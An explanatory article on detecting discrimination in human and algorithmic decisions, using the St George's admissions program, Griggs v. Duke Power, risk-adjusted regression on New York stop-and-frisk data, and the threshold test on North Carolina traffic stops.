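# Detecting discrimination in decisions with machine learning, and keeping past bias out of trained models

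## What counts as discrimination, and what decision records contain

Statistical studies of discrimination examine decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, bail or a job interview, for signs that the decision-maker held some groups to a different standard. A group here means people who share a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts differential treatment. Banks, courts and employers use their records of past decisions to build machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in old cases and apply them to new ones. If the old decisions were discriminatory, the model may repeat the discrimination. A much simpler program had already done so at a London medical school by the early 1980s.

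### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. Selectors read the forms and invited roughly a quarter of applicants to interview, and about 70 per cent of those interviewed got an offer, so most rejections came before the interview. Geoffrey Franglen wrote a program to take over the initial screening. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes him as the school's vice-dean and one of its selectors. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, reports that by 1979 the program's gradings had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's, and that by 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

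Franglen wanted to save work and to remove inconsistencies between selectors. According to a report by the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then investigated racial discrimination in Britain, "the program aimed to mimic the judgements of the selectors" (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). Franglen watched what the selectors did over several years and adjusted the program until it did the same. To match them, he had to include negative weights for women and for applicants classed as "non-Caucasian". The national application form had no question about race, so the program used surname and place of birth instead.

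In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, passed an office where an administrator was running the program, and asked the administrator to enter the same applicant twice. Collier recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that the applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. Higher scores were worse, and the applicant would have been interviewed with a 19 but rejected with a 37. The 18-point gap fits the Commission's findings, which IEEE Spectrum reports as a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being female.

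Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988). As many as 60 applicants a year, or 3 per cent, may have lost an interview purely because of their race or sex, and the school held only about 500 interviews a year.

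The 90–95 per cent match measured agreement with the selectors, so a program that copied their discrimination would score higher than one that left it out. The administrators had nevertheless taken the match as evidence that the program could replace the selectors. Lowry and Macpherson make the related point that the program added no new bias and reflected the bias already in the system.

The case involves two separate tasks. The first is to find out whether the selectors discriminated, which an investigator does by trying to explain their past choices. The second is to build a program from the same files without carrying the discrimination over, which requires the developer to decide whether the past choices are worth predicting at all. Completing the first task is not enough to complete the second, because someone can prove that a set of decisions was biased and still not know what the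 unbiased decisions would have been.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. St George's is a clear case, since changing the applicant's race and sex changed the score. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages a group without justification. British law makes roughly the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

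The second idea goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. This was open disparate treatment. The company ended the policy the year the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect. From then on, anyone who wanted to move out of Labor needed a high school diploma. New recruits to the better-paid departments needed a diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. Existing staff without a diploma could later qualify by passing two tests, but the pass marks were set near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

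These rules applied to everyone, but their effects were far from equal. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. In another employer's case, 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

The Court did not dispute that Duke Power had adopted the rules without meaning to discriminate, and it noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. It still ruled against the company, because Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. An employer whose requirement shuts out a group must show that the requirement relates to the job, and Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements did. Some evidence suggested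 that the diploma rule did not, since white employees hired before it had continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions without a diploma.

An uneven effect is therefore not enough by itself. The Court was explicit that the Act does not oblige an employer to hire anyone for belonging to a minority, and that a test which measures ability to do the job may stay. (Statute and case law still recognise disparate impact, although President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing it.)

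The two concepts require different evidence. Disparate treatment depends on whether the person's group affected the decision. Disparate impact also requires a judgement about which criteria the job or loan justifies, and no statistic can supply that judgement. An analyst who compared only Duke Power workers with the same diploma and test results might have found that the company treated them alike, and would have missed the question of whether the jobs justified requiring the diploma and tests.

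### Dislike and prediction

Economists classify discrimination differently, by its motive. *The Economics of Discrimination* (Gary Becker, 1957) models what is usually called taste-based discrimination. An employer who dislikes a group acts as if hiring one of its members at a wage w cost w(1 + d), where d measures the strength of the dislike. Such an employer loses profit by turning away people who would have earned the firm money.

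Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973 described employers who need feel no dislike at all. They cannot see an applicant's ability, only an imperfect sign of it such as a test score, and they use the average of the applicant's group to fill in what the score leaves uncertain. In Phelps's model the employer's best estimate is

estimated ability = r × score + (1 − r) × group average,

where r runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. Suppose r is 0.6 and two applicants both score 70. One belongs to a group that averages 60, the other to a group that averages 50. The estimates come out at 66 and 62. An employer who hires everyone above 65 takes the first applicant and refuses the second, on identical scores. This is statistical discrimination. If the averages are right it costs the employer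 nothing, which is why it can persist where dislike would be expensive. It is still disparate treatment, because the second applicant would have got the job as a member of the first group.

In their editorial, Lowry and Macpherson give two examples from medicine. Committees may pass over women because they expect them to want time off for their families, and overseas doctors because some speak poor English. Lowry and Macpherson accept both worries as genuine but consider the response a bad one. Rejecting everyone with a foreign name is an inefficient way to exclude people with weak English, since committees could test their English instead. Concern about English could not justify the rejections at St George's, because everyone who applied on the national form would have had a good command of the language.

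That last detail suggests that the belief about the group may be false, a possibility the simple version of the theory leaves out. A wrong average in Phelps's formula produces refusals just as reliably as a right one. We also cannot infer the motive from the result. Franglen's program penalised a non-European name by 15 points, which is compatible with selectors who disliked foreigners, selectors who misjudged them, or a mixture of both on the same panel.

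### What a decision record holds

Most work on the subject starts from a table with one row per person. The table below is an invented example for a bank that lends to some applicants and refuses others.

| Applicant | Group | Income | Missed payments | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | £31,000 | 0 | lent | repaid |
| 2 | B | £31,000 | 0 | refused | – |
| 3 | A | £24,000 | 1 | lent | defaulted |
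| 4 | B | £38,000 | 0 | lent | repaid |
| 5 | not recorded | £24,000 | 1 | refused | – |
| 6 | B | £27,000 | 2 | refused | – |

The covariates are what the bank recorded about the person before the decision, in this case income and missed payments. The decision is what the bank did, and the outcome is what happened afterwards.

Applicants 1 and 2 match on everything in the table except their group, and only one got the loan. This looks like clear discrimination, but the loan officer met both applicants and may have had a reason that the table doesn't record. The officer may have learned that applicant 2 was about to lose her job, or may have disliked her accent. Decision-makers nearly always know more than they write down, and some of what they know is a legitimate reason for the decision.

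The outcome column has a different kind of gap. Nobody knows whether applicants 2, 5 and 6 would have repaid a loan, because they never got one. The decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, so outcomes are missing for the people whose treatment is most in question. St George's filled part of this gap by accident, through clearing, the summer process in which British universities offer their remaining places to applicants who have exam results but no place. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37 per cent of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came in through clearing, against 11 per cent of Caucasian entrants. Evidently, many good candidates had no offer until their grades were known. Few institutions learn even this much about the people they might have turned away.

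Decision records often omit the person's group too. The national form had no question about race, so the program guessed it from surname and birthplace, and would probably have classed a Black applicant called Williams, born in London, as Caucasian. Without data on race, the school also did not see the problem. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, and by that measure St George's looked better than its neighbours. Lowry and Macpherson point out that the share of minority students means little without their share among applicants, which nobody knew. The Commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the form, and national monitoring of applicants began in 1990.

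### Training a model, and what a label is

In supervised learning, a developer gives a computer many examples, each with the right answer, and the computer works out a rule for getting from the example to the answer. The recorded answer is called the label. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a spam filter trained on a million emails, 60 per cent of which people have marked as spam. The mark is the label, and the filter learns which words, senders and spelling mistakes tend to go with it.

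For the bank, the rule could be a score that adds points for each thousand pounds of income and subtracts points for each missed payment. The computer starts with arbitrary point values and scores every row. It measures how far the scores are from the labels, then adjusts the point values slightly to reduce the total error. It repeats these steps until the error stops falling. The developer then checks the finished model on rows held back from training.

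Franglen did something similar by hand. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes the school's old admission files as training data. That is a fair analogy, but according to the Commission, a person made the adjustments. Franglen had to write in the penalty for women himself, where a colleague could in principle have read it, whereas a learning algorithm can pick up an equivalent penalty from the files without anyone asking for it or noticing.

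Either the decision column or the outcome column in the table could serve as the label. A model trained on the decision column learns to do what the loan officers did, which was the plan at St George's. A model trained on the outcome column learns to predict repayment, but in this table it can learn only from applicants 1, 3 and 4. Other settings have no obvious label. An employer who wants software to pick out good employees must first decide how to measure a good employee, and Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a firm that judges employees by punctuality. If immigrants are on average poorer and live further from work, they will arrive late more often, and the software will rate them lower even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

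Bias can sit in three parts of such a table, and each affects a trained model in its own way:

- The inputs are biased when a covariate carries the mark of earlier discrimination or means different things in different groups, as a diploma did in a state with segregated schools.
- The labels are biased when the gap between what someone recorded and what the developer wants to know differs by group, as with punctuality and good work.
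- The sample is biased when some people are likelier than others to be in the table at all, as in police records from a city where officers concentrate on certain neighbourhoods.

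## Comparing decision rates: which factors to adjust for

The simplest check for discrimination is to compare how often each group received a favourable decision. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because groups may differ in ways that bear on the decision. If a smaller share of one group's applicants can afford a loan, even an impartial lender will refuse a larger share of them. Analysts therefore adjust the comparison for other recorded facts, and many disputes over the results are about which facts they chose.

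A comparison of this kind is called a benchmark test. In one common form, the analyst picks a pool of qualified people, such as all applicants above a minimum credit rating, and checks whether minorities make up the same share of borrowers as of the pool. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, liken choosing the pool to choosing the variables in a regression, where the analyst has to make the choice explicitly.

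### A regression on everything recorded

The standard procedure takes everyone who faced the decision, keeps the covariates, and looks for the weights that best reproduce what the decision-maker did:

Pr(A = 1) = α + δG + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

For a bank, A is 1 if it lent to the applicant, G is 1 for members of the group under study and 0 for everyone else, and X₁ to Xₖ are covariates such as income and missed payments. The weight of interest, δ, is the gap in lending rates between group members and other applicants with the same covariates. A δ of −0.08 means the bank lent to group members eight percentage points less often than to matching applicants outside the group. Many studies use a logistic version, which measures the gap in odds instead.

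Researchers call this kitchen-sink regression because they usually include every covariate they have except obvious stand-ins for the group, such as hair and eye colour in a study of race.

### Too few controls and too many

Suppose an employer receives 200 white and 200 Black applicants and hires everyone with a high school diploma and nobody else.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
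| With a diploma (all hired) | 160 | 80 |
| Without a diploma (all rejected) | 40 | 120 |
| Share hired | 80% | 40% |

Suppose also that the diploma has nothing to do with productivity, and that half the applicants in every cell of the table would do the job well. The raw gap in hiring is 40 points. Adjusting for the diploma reduces the gap to zero, because the employer hired every applicant with a diploma and rejected everyone else. Adjusting for productivity leaves it at 40 points, because the employer hired 80 of the 100 productive white applicants and 40 of the 100 productive Black applicants.

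The zero is a correct answer to whether the employer treated applicants differently because of race, but the wrong answer to whether the diploma rule excluded Black applicants without good reason. An analyst who used it to conclude that the rule was not discriminatory would commit included-variable bias, which means adjusting for a factor that does not justify the decision.

Suppose instead that the diploma holders are exactly the productive applicants. The counts in the table stay the same, but the 40-point gap disappears once the analyst compares equally productive people. If the files had no diploma column and no other measure of productivity, the analyst would report 40 points of unjustified disparity where there was none, an error called omitted-variable bias.

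In these examples, adjusting for too few factors raises the estimated gap and adjusting for too many lowers it. But leaving out a factor can also hide part of the gap, as happens with qualifications when the group treated worse is also better qualified.

The bias from a bad control does not come from a badly fitted model. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, show this with a simplified version of *Griggs*, the Duke Power case. Half the staff are Black and half hold a diploma. Experience E runs evenly from 0 to 1, H is 1 for diploma holders, and an employee's chance of promotion is E × H. Race plays no part in the formula. If ρ is the correlation between being Black and holding a diploma, the gap in promotion rates is

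- 0 after adjusting for experience and the diploma,
- ρ/2 after adjusting for experience alone.

When ρ is −0.4, 30 per cent of Black staff and 70 per cent of white staff hold a diploma, and the promotion rate for Black staff is 20 percentage points lower than for white staff with the same experience. The regression that includes the diploma fits the company's decisions perfectly, yet it estimates a racial gap of zero.

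### Ayres's argument and the reply to it

The term included-variable bias comes from Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, who argued that controlling for education could hide the effect of Duke Power's diploma rule. Hutchins, in *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, reports a second example from a talk Ayres gave at Harvard. Analysts of traffic stops in Los Angeles had controlled for the officer's age, sex and record of complaints. These factors may well affect whether an officer asks to search a car, but they cannot justify the search.

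An analyst could make any gap look unjustified by leaving out the factors that explain it. Robert Bornholz and the economist James Heckman raise this concern about kidney transplants in *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation* (2004). American rules gave priority to patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's, which favoured white patients, and Ayres wanted to leave most of the matching variable out of the test. Bornholz and Heckman object that matching predicts how long a transplant survives. A regression without it measures a difference between groups but cannot show that the difference is unjustified. They defend even the diploma in this setting, since patients have to follow complicated instructions after the operation and more schooling may help.

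The objection holds against dropping every variable that correlates with race. Ayres's more careful version kept variables with a valid justification, and he proposed capping the weight of doubtful ones. Suppose borrowers without full paperwork cost a lender £100 extra to process, and the lender charges them £300 more. The analyst would count £100 of the extra charge as explained and leave the other £200 in the racial gap. But someone has to work out a cap for each doubtful variable and defend it against the other side's expert.

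### Risk-adjusted regression

In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) use recorded outcomes to set the weights instead. They illustrate their three-step method with police searches for weapons.

**Estimate risk from all covariates.** Let W be 1 if the person is carrying a weapon and X be everything the officer knew when deciding. The risk is

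R = Pr(W = 1 | X).

For an outcome on a scale, such as the amount a borrower repays, the measure of risk is the expected value E[W | X]. Even in a test for discrimination, the analyst can include the person's group and any stand-ins for it, because the model is used only to measure risk and leaving the group out can distort the measurement. For instance, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that omits sex would overstate women's risk.

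**Regress decisions on risk and group alone.** The quantity to estimate (the estimand) is the difference in search rates between group j and a reference group, numbered 1, at the same level of risk, averaged over risk levels:

E[ Pr(A = 1 | C = j, R) − Pr(A = 1 | C = 1, R) ]

where A is 1 if the officer searched and C is the person's group. In practice Jung and colleagues fit a straight-line approximation,

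Pr(A = 1 | C, R) ≈ βⱼ + γR for a member of group j,

and report dⱼ = βⱼ − β₁. A positive dⱼ means that officers searched members of group j more often than equally risky members of the reference group.

In the hiring example, the first step would show that a diploma does not predict productivity, so every applicant would get the same estimate and the gap would stay at 40 points. In the version where diploma holders are the productive ones, they would get higher estimates than other applicants and the gap would fall to zero. The analyst does not have to decide whether to adjust for the diploma, because it affects the estimates only to the extent that it predicts productivity.

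**Bound the result for errors in risk.** Officers notice things they don't write down, and nobody knows whether the people they left unsearched had weapons. The estimated risks R̂ᵢ will therefore differ from the true risks Rᵢ. The analyst assumes a limit ε on the average size of the error across all n people,

(1/n) Σᵢ |R̂ᵢ − Rᵢ| ≤ ε,

and finds the smallest and largest dⱼ that any true risks within this limit could produce. The data narrow the possibilities further, because the average risk of the people searched in each group must match the share of them found with weapons.

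This is a search over more than a million unknown risks, but once the average risks of the searched and unsearched people in each group are fixed, dⱼ depends on the individual risks only through the average of their squares. A computer finds the smallest and largest possible values of that average, then repeats the calculation for different guesses about the people officers did not search. Jung and colleagues published the procedure as a software package called *rar*, which takes a few seconds on the New York data.

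### Stop and frisk in New York

American police may stop a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may frisk the person (pat down the outer clothing) if they believe he or she is armed. In 2008 four men sued New York City over its use of these powers, on behalf of everyone in their position. After a nine-week trial, the judge ruled in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (Scheindlin, 2013) that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth. She also appointed a monitor to oversee changes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of American court cases.

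Statisticians had already disagreed about the right benchmark. Greg Ridgeway of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared the people police stopped with descriptions of crime suspects, and found that officers frisked white suspects only slightly less often than non-white suspects in similar circumstances. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *unit 4 evidence packet*, Jeffrey Fagan, who wrote an expert report for the *Floyd* case, objected that the benchmark was based on violent crime and that Ridgeway had matched stops without considering which crime prompted them.

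Jung and colleagues used 2.2 million stops from 2008 to 2011. After each stop, officers had to complete a form giving the time and place, the person's age, sex and race, the suspected crime, and reasons such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements". Frisks suit the method because the law allows them only for the officer's safety, and the form shows whether the officer found a weapon. Officers found one in only 1.7 per cent of frisks.

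Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black pedestrians and 58 per cent of the Hispanic pedestrians, raw gaps of 13 and 14 points. A regression that adjusted for everything recorded before the frisk reduced the gaps to 3 or 4 points. By that measure, the recorded factors seem to explain most of the disparity.

For the risk-adjusted version, Jung and colleagues trained a model on the frisks among about a million stops from 2008 and 2009. They then used it to estimate the risk that each person stopped in 2010 and 2011 had a weapon, whether or not that person was frisked. This covered about 1.2 million stops. The model predicted risk reasonably well: given one frisked person with a weapon and one without, it ranked the first as riskier 81 per cent of the time. Its predictions also matched the rates at which officers found weapons in each racial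 group. After adjusting for this risk alone, officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white pedestrians. Leaving race out of the risk model made almost no difference.

The adjusted gap is larger than the raw one because the white pedestrians were the riskier group. The model put their average chance of carrying a weapon at 2.7 per cent, against 1.5 per cent for Black and 1.7 per cent for Hispanic pedestrians. In the straight-line model,

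dⱼ = raw gap − γ × (average risk in group j − average risk in the reference group),

so a lower average risk in group j adds to the gap whenever officers frisk riskier people more often. The kitchen-sink figure is small because officers relied on signs like furtive movements, which they recorded more often for some races than others and which predicted weapons poorly. The regression treats every such sign as a good reason for a frisk.

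The 2019 version of the work also tests the regressions on simulated stops, where the true disparity is known. Jung and colleagues generated frisks from the recorded covariates without using race, so the simulated officers committed no disparate treatment. At equal risk, they still frisked Black pedestrians at about 1.6 times the odds for white pedestrians, and Hispanic pedestrians at about 1.7 times. The kitchen-sink regression found almost no gap, while the risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true figures.

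### How far the New York result can be trusted

To choose a realistic ε, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 yes-or-no entries describing the circumstances of each stop, including "fits description" and "changing direction at sight of officer". These entries are central to the legal case for a stop. Deleting them changed the risk estimates by 0.7 percentage points on average, which is 44 per cent of the 1.7 per cent base rate (calculated before rounding). If the original estimates are off by that much, the true gap is still at least 7.5 percentage points for both groups.

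That could halve the headline figure, but it leaves a substantial disparity. The exercise assumes that what officers saw but didn't record matters no more than what they wrote on the form. That limit seems generous because the form has so many boxes, but no analysis of the forms can prove that it holds.

The result is much less secure in some neighbourhoods than it is citywide. Police might have a defensible reason to frisk more readily in some places, for example because more officers are available there. Jung and colleagues therefore split the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial make-up of the people stopped, and found similar gaps in each. But in the precincts where at least 97 per cent of the people stopped were non-white, an average error of 0.7 points could reverse the sign of the gap.

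All of these figures also leave out any bias in the decision to stop someone. If officers stopped Black and Hispanic pedestrians on weaker grounds, as the lower average risks suggest, a study of frisks misses that part of the harm, along with any unreported stops. CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), part of the court-ordered process that followed *Floyd*, examined how often officers failed to record stops.

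### What the method needs

Before choosing risk-adjusted regression, an analyst should check that the records can support it:

- There must be an outcome that captures what the decision was for. University admissions often fail here, because colleges want several things at once and cannot say how much of each.
- The covariates must be rich enough to estimate risk credibly. The error bound shows how much damage a poor estimate could do, but it doesn't repair the estimate.
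- The records must show each person's group, or allow a reasonable estimate of it.
- Outcomes must exist for enough people to train the model, and the analyst has to extend its predictions to people whose outcomes nobody saw.

Some decisions have a legitimate aim besides the main outcome. For example, finding a weapon near a school may matter more than finding one elsewhere, and an analyst can account for this by adding distance from a school to the second regression. The analyst needs to state a reason for each added factor, because a long list would turn the method back into a kitchen-sink regression.

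### Which legal question each regression answers

Kitchen-sink regression is suited to testing for disparate treatment. If decision rates still differ between groups after matching people on every legitimate factor, group membership may have influenced the decisions. Courts hearing an equal-protection claim usually want other evidence of intent too, such as an official's own words. A small gap doesn't rule out intent. American lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, and a regression that controlled for neighbourhood would have found no racial discrimination in it. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, warn that researchers often control for too much even when testing for disparate treatment, because adding a control means accepting that factor as free of racial motive.

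A disparate-impact claim has three elements, and each calls for a different comparison. The plaintiff first shows that the policy falls more heavily on one group, and raw rates are enough for this. The defendant must then justify the difference. Risk-adjusted regression addresses this second element by testing whether differences in risk account for the gap. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a workable alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

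Grossman and colleagues tested for such an alternative in about 1.5 million police stops across California in 2022. They estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband and simulated rules under which officers searched only people above a set risk level. Some of these rules would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps. New York's officers also had room to improve, since they frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40 per cent of the time. Courts have not said whether an organisation must switch to a statistical rule if it would do better.

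The US Constitution prohibits intentional discrimination by public bodies, but disparate impact is unlawful only where a statute prohibits it, as in employment, housing and credit. The 15-point gap in New York would therefore not by itself have won the equal-protection claim in *Floyd*.

### When the answer depends on the level of risk

In the New York comparison, risk-decision curves, which plot each group's frisk rate against risk, are higher for Black and Hispanic pedestrians than for white pedestrians at every level of risk. Any way of averaging the gap across risk levels therefore leads to the same conclusion, that Black and Hispanic pedestrians were frisked more often than white pedestrians of similar risk.

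The Black and Hispanic curves cross. Among low-risk people, officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black ones, and among high-risk people they did the reverse. An invented example shows what this does to a single summary figure:

| | Group P frisked | Group Q frisked | Gap (P − Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 45% | +5 points |
| High risk | 60% | 70% | −10 points |

If 80 per cent of the people stopped are low-risk, the average gap is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +2 points, and group P appears to be treated worse. If half are low-risk, the average gap is −2.5 points, and group Q appears to be treated worse. The officers' behaviour at each level of risk is the same in both cases. If most of group P were low-risk and most of group Q high-risk, most members of each group would be frisked more often than equally risky members of the other.

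The estimand weights each risk level by how common it is among everyone stopped. This is a reasonable convention, but Jung and colleagues know of no disparate-impact ruling that requires it or any other. The nearest precedent they offer is *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), where the Supreme Court held that one stage of a selection process can have a disparate impact on a group even if the process as a whole favours that group. By analogy, better treatment at one risk level might not excuse worse treatment at another, but *Teal* concerned stages of selection and did not settle this question. Until a court does, an analyst should plot the curves before reporting an average and, if they cross, give the gap at each risk level.

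## Comparing success rates: outcome tests and how they mislead

A benchmark test needs a good measure of who deserved the loan or the search, and decision records often lack one. Gary Becker, the economist behind the theory of taste-based discrimination, proposed an alternative called the outcome test, which compares how the decisions turned out. If borrowers from one group repay more often than other borrowers, the bank may have lent to that group only when an applicant looked exceptionally safe.

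Suppose a bank lends to any man with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying but requires 70 per cent from women. It refuses some women who are more likely to repay than some of the men it accepts. The stricter rule also excludes the riskiest borrowers among the women, so the women who get loans repay more often than the men who do. An analyst doesn't need to know what the loan officers saw, because anything relevant they noticed will show up in repayment. The outcome test therefore avoids the omitted-variable bias that affects benchmark tests.

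The pattern reverses for police searches, where a group that officers search on weaker evidence will have a lower hit rate (the share of searches that find contraband such as drugs or weapons). In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (2025), Gaebler and Goel list studies that have used the outcome test on lending, hiring, publishing and elections, and note that it is particularly prominent in criminal justice.

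Discrimination in this literature means a double standard, with different thresholds of risk for different groups. It includes both a bank that dislikes a group and a bank that applies one cut-off to a faulty credit score that understates how often the group repays. It excludes accurate statistical discrimination, because the employer in Phelps's model applies one cut-off to accurate estimates of everyone's ability. Becker (1992) notes in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* that people may invest less in education and training when employers expect little of them, so an employer's belief about a group may be accurate because employers held it.

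### Averages and thresholds

Becker argued that, without discrimination, borrowers from both groups should repay at the same rate even if one group's applicants are less creditworthy overall. This is true of borrowers right at the cut-off for approval. But the records give the average repayment rate for all borrowers, most of whom may be well above the cut-off, and that average depends on how risk is spread within each group. This problem is called infra-marginality.

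Take a bank with 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 50 |
| 30% | 20 | 40 |

If the bank lends to everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, it approves 80 applicants from A, of whom 60 repay (36 + 24), and 60 from B, of whom 39 repay (9 + 30). The next table shows this policy and two others.

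| Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | A approved | B approved | A repaid | B repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 10% | 75% | 90% |
| 30% | 50% | 100% | 60% | 66% | 65% |

Under the single 50 per cent cut-off, group A repays more often, so an analyst using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that A is held to a stricter standard. The weakest borrowers in both groups have the same 60 per cent chance of repaying. A's average is higher only because more of its applicants are very likely to repay.

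When the bank requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment from group B, B's approval rate falls to 10 per cent and its repayment rate rises to 90 per cent. The benchmark test and the outcome test both correctly indicate discrimination against B. In the last row, the bank favours A by lending to all of A's applicants, yet A still repays slightly more often than B. The outcome test would again suggest discrimination against A, even though A has the easier terms.

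*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example with drivers. White drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Officers who search every driver whose chance is above 10 per cent will find contraband in 75 per cent of searches of white drivers and 50 per cent of searches of Black drivers. The officers apply the same threshold to everyone, but the difference in success rates makes it look as if they search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

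Economists tried to fix the test by adding assumptions. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) modelled drivers who carry contraband less often when they are more likely to be searched, until the hit rate equals the officers' threshold. Critics replied that few drivers know how likely they are to be searched. Anwar and Fang (2006) compared officers of different races, but this approach misses discrimination if all the officers are equally biased.

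### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues set out to estimate the thresholds themselves. Their threshold test models each traffic stop in three steps:

1. The officer looks at the evidence and arrives at a probability p that the driver has contraband. Among stopped drivers of race r in department d, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with mean φ_rd and a second parameter, λ_rd, that controls its spread.
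2. The officer searches if p is at least t_rd, the department's threshold for that race.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

The predicted search rate is the share of the curve above the threshold, and the predicted hit rate is the average of p in that part. A computer estimates the curves and thresholds together by finding combinations that reproduce the recorded rates.

Each race in each department has three unknowns but only two recorded rates, the search rate and the hit rate. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented red and blue drivers. In one version, officers search red drivers at a threshold of 30 per cent and blue drivers at 35 per cent. In another, the thresholds are 30 and 25 per cent. In both versions, officers search 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39 and 44 per cent. Officers discriminate against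 red drivers in the first version and against blue drivers in the second, but it is impossible to tell which from the rates alone.

The model gets round this by assuming that race and department have separate effects that combine in a fixed way:

φ_rd = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d) and λ_rd = exp(λ_r + λ_d),

where logit⁻¹ converts a sum on the log-odds scale back into a probability. With four races and 100 departments, this cuts the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, against 800 recorded rates. (It takes at least three races and five departments to get below the number of rates.) The price is a strong assumption. If stopped Black drivers are likelier than stopped white drivers to carry contraband in one department, the model requires the same to hold in every department.

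### Traffic stops in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops made by the state's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014. They left out the state patrol, whose officers search far less often.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10) |
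| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16) |

Statewide, the benchmark and outcome tests both suggest discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers, but their results conflict for Asian drivers. Among individual departments, both tests pointed to discrimination against Black drivers in 57 and against white drivers in one, and their results conflicted in the other 42. The estimated thresholds were lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

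Raleigh is one of the places where the tests disagree. Its officers searched 4 per cent of Black drivers and 2 per cent of white drivers, but their hit rate was also higher for Black drivers, at 16 per cent against 13 per cent. The outcome test alone would suggest discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6 per cent, and white drivers when it was at least 9 per cent. In its model, the higher hit rate came from a larger share of Black drivers who were very likely to have contraband. Some evidence outside the model supports this explanation. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeed about half the time.

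The direction of the statewide result held when Simoiu and colleagues split the stops by year, time of day, age and sex, and when they simulated officers whose thresholds varied from stop to stop. They also replaced race with the day of the week and with the season and, as hoped, found little "discrimination" by either. The size of the gap is much less certain. When they counted only searches based on probable cause, and excluded some that might reflect a driver's probation status, the thresholds became 40 per cent for white drivers, 38 for Asian, 21 for Hispanic and 8 for Black drivers. The gap between white and Black drivers grew from 8 points to 32.

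A lower threshold may also have a legitimate explanation that isn't in the data. Officers might accept weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious offence, or search more readily in heavily policed neighbourhoods where a search takes less time.

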